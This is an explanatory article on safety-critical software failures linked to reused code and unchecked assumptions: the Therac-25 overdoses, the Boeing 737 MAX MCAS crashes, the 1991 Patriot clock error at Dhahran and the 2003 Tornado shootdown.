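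1. The operator typed "x" and moved to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the choice in a two-byte variable and set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine read one of the two bytes and loaded the settings for an X-ray beam.
3. The routine then began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. A delay routine ran several times during this period. It was supposed to watch for edits, but it did so only while another flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run.
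4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. A separate task read the other byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The magnets finished. The data-entry routine had missed the edit, found the completion flag set, and let the treatment go ahead.

The machine then fired a beam with X-ray settings while the turntable was in the electron position. The screen showed the electron prescription the operator wanted, and the software had no check comparing the beam settings with the turntable. Leveson and Turner took this explanation from AECL and warn that it leaves some questions open.

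AECL had also made fast editing more likely. Operators of the first system complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. An experienced operator could then correct one letter and move through the rest of the screen in a few seconds. The code depended on an unwritten assumption that no one would finish an edit while the magnets were being set.

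### A safety check that switched itself off

The 1987 Yakima overdose had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. Pressing a "set" button should then have returned it to the treatment position. While the machine waited, a setup routine ran several hundred times, each time adding 1 to a one-byte variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

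Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so it overflowed to zero on every 256th pass, much as the warehouse cart's squared speed overflowed its 16-bit cell. The operator pressed "set" during one of these overflows, so the program skipped the check and turned on the full 25-million-volt beam while the mirror was still in place, with no target and no scanning magnets to spread the beam.

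Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. If one pass in 256 was dangerous and a tester pressed the button at random moments, 50 attempts would have had about an 18% chance of hitting a dangerous pass. AECL corrected the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of incrementing it.

It is unclear how many of the earlier accidents this fault caused. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews with hospital physicists, says it caused the Hamilton overdose and both Yakima overdoses. Leveson and Turner consider the fault a fairly well established cause of only the 1987 accident, although an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought it probably explained Hamilton too. The Marietta accident has no confirmed cause.

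### Why the Therac-20 hurt nobody

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same editing fault. The centre used its Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences blew the fuses by triggering the same fault that had killed the patients in Tyler.

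On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam off when the settings were wrong, so the fault was only a nuisance. The machine's injury record was evidence of how well the software and circuits worked together, and could not be used to judge how the software would perform without the circuits. If the software had produced a hundred dangerous settings and the circuits had blocked them all, the record would still have contained no injuries.

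The tripped fuses were evidence of the fault, but nobody reported them to the Therac-25's designers, according to *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016). The paper also argues that engineers considered the software fault-free because the Therac-20 had run without failures. That is plausible, but Leveson and Turner report that the quality assurance manager did not know the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 code, which complicates the explanation. AECL's own documents cite testing and use as grounds for confidence, but even long failure-free use supports a claim only about the conditions in which the software ran.

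*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) compares simplified models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25, with the operator, terminal, beam and turntable represented as small state machines. When the operator followed the expected steps, both models passed a check that no X-ray beam fired without the flattener in place. A tool then searched for departures from those steps under which each model stayed safe. The Therac-20 model stayed safe when the operator went back and changed the mode, but the Therac-25 model did not. Blocking the keyboard until the turntable had finished moving made the two models equally safe.

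The model shows that a verification result can depend on an assumption about how the operator behaves, but not that the method would have found the real fault in 1982. The researchers already knew about the accidents when they built the model, and the operator in it switches from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of what happened at Tyler.

### A safety analysis without the software

AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, before any of the accidents, using a fault tree. This is a diagram that starts from a dangerous event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Engineers then estimate a probability for each cause.

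The analysis assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The fault tree did include boxes for "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL gave no justification for either number.

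If the second figure was the chance per treatment, the computer would select the wrong mode once in 250 million treatments. Eleven machines each giving 100 treatments a day would need more than 600 years to give that many. But the figure apparently covered only a computer that had broken or suffered a random error, whereas the computer at Tyler worked normally and carried out faulty instructions. The Ariane designers made the same mistake when they planned only for random hardware failures.

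AECL did include software in its later analysis, finished after the accidents, but it gave every kind of software error the same failure rate. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every kind of car failure the same rate. A code inspection by an outside consultant was more useful. The consultant could not reach a high level of confidence in the software that controlled scanning and energy selection, so AECL added interlocks for both functions that did not depend on the computer. Analysts can avoid made-up failure rates by identifying which software commands would be dangerous and what would stop them.

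### Why the first repairs failed

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce a switch failure, but they found that a single faulty switch could give an ambiguous reading. They changed the design to tolerate one faulty switch and had the software check the turntable's position more often. AECL then told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

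The Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic both called for an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at that time. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three.

The Yakima clinic received the modifications in September 1985, and its first overdose followed in December. The staff looked for other explanations, including the patient's heating pad, partly because of AECL's claim about the improvement. In February 1986 AECL wrote that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused the patient's burn, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The first Tyler accident happened less than four weeks later.

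After the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan. The first plan, in June 1986, included a software repair for the editing fault and a circuit, independent of the software, that would stop the beam after one excessive pulse. The FDA spent months asking for test plans and documentation, and insisted on regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after every change to check that what worked before still works.

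AECL had not yet installed these changes when the counter fault caused the accident at Yakima in January 1987. An AECL manager said that the changes would have prevented it. That is plausible for the new circuit, which responded to excessive radiation whatever the cause, but the repair to the editing code would not have fixed the counter fault.

In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and the restriction lasted until August. The final plan kept the single-pulse circuit and added a device that showed the turntable's position. It also added interlocks that blocked the beam when the turntable was in the wrong place, and it included more than 20 software changes. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain AECL had found every software problem, but was confident the added safety features would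 prevent another catastrophe.

### Reuse or poor engineering

Many writers attribute the accidents to poor engineering and do not mention reuse. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists the race condition, poor coordination between tasks, missing hardware protection and a lack of systematic analysis. Fleischman, in *Electronic Voting Systems and the Therac-25*, reads Leveson and Turner's findings as describing a "poorly and carelessly designed system". Leveson and Turner say the basic mistakes were poor software engineering and relying on software for safety.

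AECL made mistakes that would have been dangerous in entirely new software too. It produced very little software documentation, apparently tested individual parts only minimally, and failed to follow up reports of injuries. Its error messages did not tell operators that a patient might be in danger. Leveson and Turner do not trace the Class3 counter behind the 1987 overdose to an older machine, so that overdose is best explained as ordinary bad programming in a machine that lacked an interlock.

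The Tyler deaths are different, because the same fault existed in the Therac-20 and was harmless there. AECL reused code from a machine whose hardware protected patients from software errors, and the company's quality assurance manager did not know where all the code had come from. Better testing might have found the fault, but Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the 1995 book *Safeware*, says the program's design made standard tests unlikely to reveal the known errors. Keeping the independent circuits would have been more dependable, because they could protect patients even if nobody knew about the fault.

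A contract for the Therac-20 routines could have helped even though nobody knew about the editing fault. The designers of the older machines knew that the computer was not responsible for safety, so they could have specified in the contract that the routines relied on independent hardware to block an unsafe beam. An engineer on the Therac-25 would then have had to keep the hardware or justify removing it.

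Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that overconfidence in reuse was "still rampant" and that engineers still replaced hardware protections with software. Leveson again treated safety as a property of the whole system and rejected the belief, found in some government standards, that reused software is safer. According to the article, much of the Therac-25 software had run on the Therac-20. According to the 1993 investigation, the program was based on the Therac-6 and included some Therac-20 routines, but the argument holds in either case.

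The 2017 article also criticises the industry's reliance on probabilistic risk assessment. In every software-related accident that Leveson had investigated or read about, such an assessment had persuaded managers that the accident could not happen. Because this sample includes only accidents, it cannot show how often the assessments are right. As an alternative, Leveson points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only evidence from observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had lost none covered by the programme in the 54 years since. Other improvements may have contributed to that record.

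Leveson also concluded that almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The Therac-25 is unusual because both of its known faults were coding errors. Even so, the 1983 analysis did not require anything outside the software to stop a dangerous beam if the code was wrong.

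## Boeing 737 MAX: a flight-control function extended beyond its first use

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within two years of the model entering service in May 2017. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights one sensor gave a false reading, and a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had already used MCAS on a military tanker, with protections that it left out of the airliner, much as AECL had left the Therac-20's independent circuits out of the Therac-25.

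### What MCAS did

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, or loses lift. The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their new housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing responded by making some aerodynamic changes and adding MCAS to the 737's existing speed trim system.

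MCAS acted through the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally tilt the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column. MCAS tilted it to change how the column felt to a pilot who was pulling the nose up. On the aircraft that Boeing first delivered, it worked in four steps:

1. MCAS became active if a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were retracted, and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed.
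2. It tilted the stabiliser in the nose-down direction at 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees.
3. When the angle fell below the threshold, it returned the stabiliser to its original position.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again.

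According to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, MCAS was meant to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier 737s. Boeing had a commercial reason to want this, because it aimed to let NG pilots move to the MAX without simulator training.

### From the tanker to low-speed flight

The tanker was the US Air Force's KC-46, which Boeing developed from its 767 airliner. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, compares the tanker's version of MCAS with the 737 MAX's. On the tanker, MCAS took data from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and had limited power to lower the nose. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on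 the column.

Boeing first intended MCAS on the MAX for high-speed wind-up turns, in which a pilot makes a turn steadily tighter. Without help from software, the aircraft risked failing the handling rules in these turns. This version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force, the extra load that a tight turn puts on the aircraft, were high, so a false angle reading in a gentle climb would not have been enough to trigger it.

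Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, and on 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved an expanded MCAS. Engineers added low-speed values to the table that determined its response and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The new version also had to work at 1 g, the load of ordinary level flight, so it could no longer require a high G-force as a second condition. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and alternated between them from flight to flight.

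In December 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another employee asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it kept running on both accident flights.

After the accidents, Boeing changed the software, and the new version resembles the tanker's:

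| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as first delivered | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | One | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One |
| Pulling back on the column | Switched MCAS off | Did not switch MCAS off | Can overcome MCAS |

### One false reading

On Lion Air flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. At takeoff, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's speed and altitude displays also disagreed with the first officer's, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both measurements. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered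 each movement until the final few, which they countered only in part.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The crew received the same warnings as the Lion Air crew, plus a general caution alert. After two activations of MCAS, they apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This was the right step in Boeing's procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed short electric trim movements, so the motor had probably been reconnected. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

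The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had survived the same fault. The captain noticed the stabiliser moving and turned it off with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he left it off and the crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. Pilots could therefore recover from the failure, but the NTSB found that the three crews each responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed.

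MCAS moved the stabiliser as its designers intended for the angle of attack it received. According to the House Transportation Committee, the dives that followed violated Boeing's own design requirements for MCAS. The fault came from combining an old sensor with a new function. On the 737 NG, a false reading could produce misleading warnings. On the MAX, it could also cause MCAS to lower the nose while the pilots were trying to interpret those warnings.

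### What the safety assessment assumed

Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating requires stronger protection. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in the conditions in which airliners normally fly as "major", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. That rating did not require Boeing to use more than one sensor.

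To check the rating, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the column and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the stick shaker did not activate and the displays agreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test how pilots responded to the stabiliser's movement, whatever its cause. This is reasonable if the cause has no other effects, but a faulty sensor also set off several warnings, which called for different procedures.

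Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, traces this figure to guidance for test flights. The guidance allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react, and the three-second figure dates back to at least 1968. The review team found no studies that supported the guidance, while a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times, even for failures that the pilots expected. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots.

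In four seconds, a stabiliser moving at 0.27 degrees per second tilts by 1.08 degrees, a movement Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. A full movement of 2.5 degrees takes just over nine seconds, about the length of the first activation on each accident flight. At the same rate, the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped the movement after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot had to do anything. The larger limit therefore made safety depend much more on the pilot's reaction time.

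Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a November 2012 simulator test, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's documents recorded the typical time as about four seconds and noted the slower case, but the company did not give this result to the FAA. This one slow response showed that a late response could be fatal, but not how often airline pilots would be late. The test took place more than three years before Boeing increased the limit.

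Repeated activations added to the danger. Boeing concluded that several were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each one. If a crew reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations. In June 2016 a Boeing employee described this possibility in an email, but did not think it was a safety problem.

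When Boeing's engineers added MCAS, they did not repeat their analysis of angle-of-attack sensor failures, because they had already rated the combination they considered the worst case as catastrophic. In that combination, one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. But a single false reading is more likely than two failures together, and MCAS had made it far more dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that the safety assessment covered the software only up to Revision C, which contained the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D and certified the aircraft with Revision E.

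### Where the investigators differ

Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesia's investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor and noted that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for the ordinary speed trim system. The NTSB focused on the assumptions about pilots and recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce. The Joint Authorities team looked mainly at certification, so the three accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

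The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the failure again in a simulator after the 2016 change and kept the rating of "major", but the Joint Authorities team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Both accounts can be true if Boeing repeated the pilot evaluation without updating the written assessment.

The hazard rating also appears to have depended on flight conditions. It was "major" in normal flight, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review refers to an MCAS failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous", a higher rating that seems to have applied to rarer conditions. For a hazardous failure, Boeing had to show a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those rarer conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000. The review team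 objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculations of this kind.

Boeing and its critics disagree about how much the FAA knew about MCAS. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later told the House committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and described it as new. But AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the expanded version. According to Courthouse News, the same investigation found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. Boeing could therefore have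 told the FAA about the change without telling the people who needed to assess it.

The sharpest disagreement concerns the Ethiopian crash. In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the accident to MCAS and the false sensor reading to an electrical defect present since the aircraft's manufacture. The American investigators agreed about MCAS but thought that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off the sensor. They and their French counterparts also thought that the Ethiopians had given too little attention to the crew's actions. The cause of the sensor's failure matters more for maintenance and manufacturing than for the design of MCAS, which should have tolerated a false reading from either cause. The House Transportation Committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that failed or needed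 repair, replacement or adjustment.

### Approving a changed aircraft

Boeing was allowed to certify the MAX as a change to the 737 rather than as a new aircraft. In 2012 it applied to amend the 737's type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design, which dated from 1967. Under the changed product rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any areas affected by the change, meet current safety rules. It can follow older rules if a change is not significant, if an area is unaffected, or if meeting the new rule would be impractical or add little safety.

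The rule saves manufacturers from proving again what has not changed, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it works for separate changes. But it does not require manufacturers to analyze every interaction across the aircraft. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the certification review, even though the sensors affected MCAS. The team therefore recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

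Boeing also cited the MAX's similarity to the NG to justify exceptions to newer rules, including parts of the rule on cockpit alerts. It argued that differences between the two models could confuse pilots, and assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737 model, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone directly to the MAX. Boeing's engineers also did not consider MCAS new, partly because the tanker already had it. The team thought that the FAA should have treated it as new because the MAX and tanker versions differed so much, and that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

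According to HSToday, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. This is more troubling than a rule violation because stricter enforcement would not have fixed the problem. An FAA review after the Lion Air crash also found no violations in Boeing's certification of MCAS, but did find gaps in the information Boeing had supplied.

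### Rules for reused software

Civil aviation has separate guidance for reusing software. Developers usually show regulators that aircraft software is acceptable by following DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. They give each program a level from A to E according to how severe the consequences of its failure could be. Programs at level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, need the most thorough verification.

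For previously developed software, DO-178C starts from a safety assessment of the new installation. If the assessment gives the same software level as before, the certification requirements are the same and the function has not changed, the developer need do no further software work. If the level is higher, the developer must supply the missing evidence. If the function has changed, the developer must find the parts that the change affects, including those linked through shared data or timing, and verify them again. Developers can also offer service history as evidence, but they must show that the earlier operating environment is relevant, that users reported problems reliably and that the software has been stable. For the inertial unit on Ariane 5, it would have been difficult to show that the earlier environment was relevant.

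These rules depend on the safety assessment. Engineers could verify every value in the MCAS table without asking whether one sensor was enough, because that question is about the system, not the code.

The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-148, issued in 2004, covers reusable software components, such as operating systems that a supplier sells for several aircraft. The FAA can accept the supplier's evidence once, so that later projects don't have to repeat all of it. In return, the supplier gives each new user a data sheet that describes the component's functions, limits and interface safety concerns, and lists the verification that remains to be done. The circular is guidance, and it covers components packaged for reuse, not every function that a manufacturer carries over from one of its aircraft to another.

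The MAX also shows a weakness in contracts. Boeing's engineers wrote down assumptions about MCAS, but in internal coordination sheets separate from the requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no obvious procedure for checking that the assumptions remained valid as the design changed. Jézéquel and Meyer wanted a precise specification attached to each reused module, but for MCAS, someone also needed to recheck the written assumptions when the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

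### What changed after the accidents

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to return to service in November 2020. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated activations as the first two safety issues, and the new software addressed both. According to a later version of the review (FAA, 2022), the work also covered the alert for disagreeing sensors, emergency checklists, wiring and pilot training.

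Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. Congress also directed the FAA to write rules for amended type certificates. These were to require manufacturers to assess safety effects on the whole aircraft, account for realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment after each significant change. Each of those requirements addresses something missing from the assessment of MCAS. Congress also told the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule, so that engineers would evaluate changes as part of the whole aircraft.

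The act barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not yet obtained approval for two more MAX models, and Congress exempted them that month. In exchange, Congress required improvements to the whole MAX fleet, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

In August 2024 the FAA revised its rule on system safety assessments, a change that an advisory group had recommended in 2001 and that the Joint Authorities team had urged it to speed up. The revised rule prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition. The FAA's guidance already included this principle when Boeing designed the MAX, but the principle applies only to failures that the manufacturer has recognised as catastrophic, and Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as "major".

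## Patriot air defence: the 1991 clock error and the 2003 downings of allied aircraft

Patriot is a mobile air defence system that the US Army developed to protect its forces in Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. Its basic unit, the battery, has one radar, a control station for the crew and eight missile launchers. The designers expected targets to fly at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. The Army later used Patriot in two wars against Iraq, in conditions the designers had not planned for. In 1991 a battery that had been running for more than four days failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

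### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no battery fired a Patriot at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated for Congress, traced the failure to a Patriot battery's software.

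A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so when the radar detected an object that resembled one, the computer had to predict the area where it would appear next. The computer calculated this from the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The system then ignored everything outside that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and the battery could fire.

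The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as a third does in decimal. The computer, a 1970s design, did arithmetic in 24-bit registers, so it cut the number short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

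Each tenth of a second therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, and the errors add up to 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how the error grew and how far it moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
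| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, about 1,680 metres per second, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either shift is far more than enough to make Patriot lose a Scud. Army officials told GAO that this happens once the gate has shifted by 50%, after about 20 hours.

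### How a partial update made the error matter

Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed that the rounding error alone did not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the crew switched the system on. Suppose the radar detects a missile twice after 100 hours, at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. If the program converts both times with the same shortened value of 0.1, the results are 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567. Both are 0.3433 seconds low, so the difference is still one second, to within about a millionth of a second.

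The Army had changed the software several times to cope with ballistic missiles. According to Skeel, one change added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The program could then convert the later pulse accurately, as 360,001, and the earlier one in the old way, as 359,999.6567. The difference became 1.3433 seconds, so the system looked for the Scud hundreds of metres beyond its real position.

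The two old errors had cancelled each other, so correcting only one of them exposed the other. A partial update also contributed to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. The new Patriot software could easily have passed ordinary regression testing, because the range gate would have moved by only 7 metres after an hour's running. To expose the error, a tester would have had to run the system for most of a day or set its clock forward. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war.

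GAO describes the loss of precision but not the missed places in the program. Skeel credits the information about them to "further inquiries" without naming anyone, so the evidence for them is thinner, but they explain why an error of one in a million could be so damaging.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israelis reported a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours of operation. Army officials thought that other users did not run their systems for so long, but they corrected the software and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran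 on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The missing limit on running time was easy to calculate. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so if it reaches 20% in 8 hours, it reaches 50% in 20. A one-line contract requiring crews to restart the system at least every 20 hours would have kept the battery tracking, and a restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the soldiers, because critics doubted that Patriots could hit Scuds reliably.

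### Automatic fire control from another system

The Army had also reused software to decide when Patriot should fire. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer replied that the designers had adapted it from Safeguard.

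Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a computer that fired too readily would have been an acceptable risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, airliners and enemy aircraft may be flying as well as missiles, and it is much easier to mistake one for another. Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, Hawley and colleagues concluded that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

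Ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement. Crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and the war left the Army confident in it. Hawley argued unsuccessfully for caution in 1992. The automatic mode came from a system built for a different purpose, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

### Tornado ZG710

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado aircraft were returning from Iraq to their base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second, ZG710, at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of the RAF board of inquiry that reconstructed the accident.

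The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. It classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal to which friendly aircraft send a coded reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles in use around the world. When ZG710 began its descent towards the base, its flight path matched them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

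An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake. The coalition used two IFF modes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's equipment worked and sent a Mode 4 challenge, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before take-off and found it working. The aircrew therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

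The battery could not try Mode 1, because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to battalion headquarters, which would normally have supplied the codes and a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The operators had about a minute to decide. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, concluded that the relay was too slow for them to check the target with headquarters in time.

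The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that the computer fired without a crew. The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, received no IFF reply, and launched. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

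The Tornado's IFF transponder seems to have been the only part that failed. The accident also depended on the computer treating a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, although an aircraft with a failed transponder doesn't reply either. McCarthy points out that the battery was left with a single means of identification, much as MCAS depended on a single sensor. Headquarters could still have radioed the crew to narrow the missile criteria, and the crew could have entered the new values by hand.

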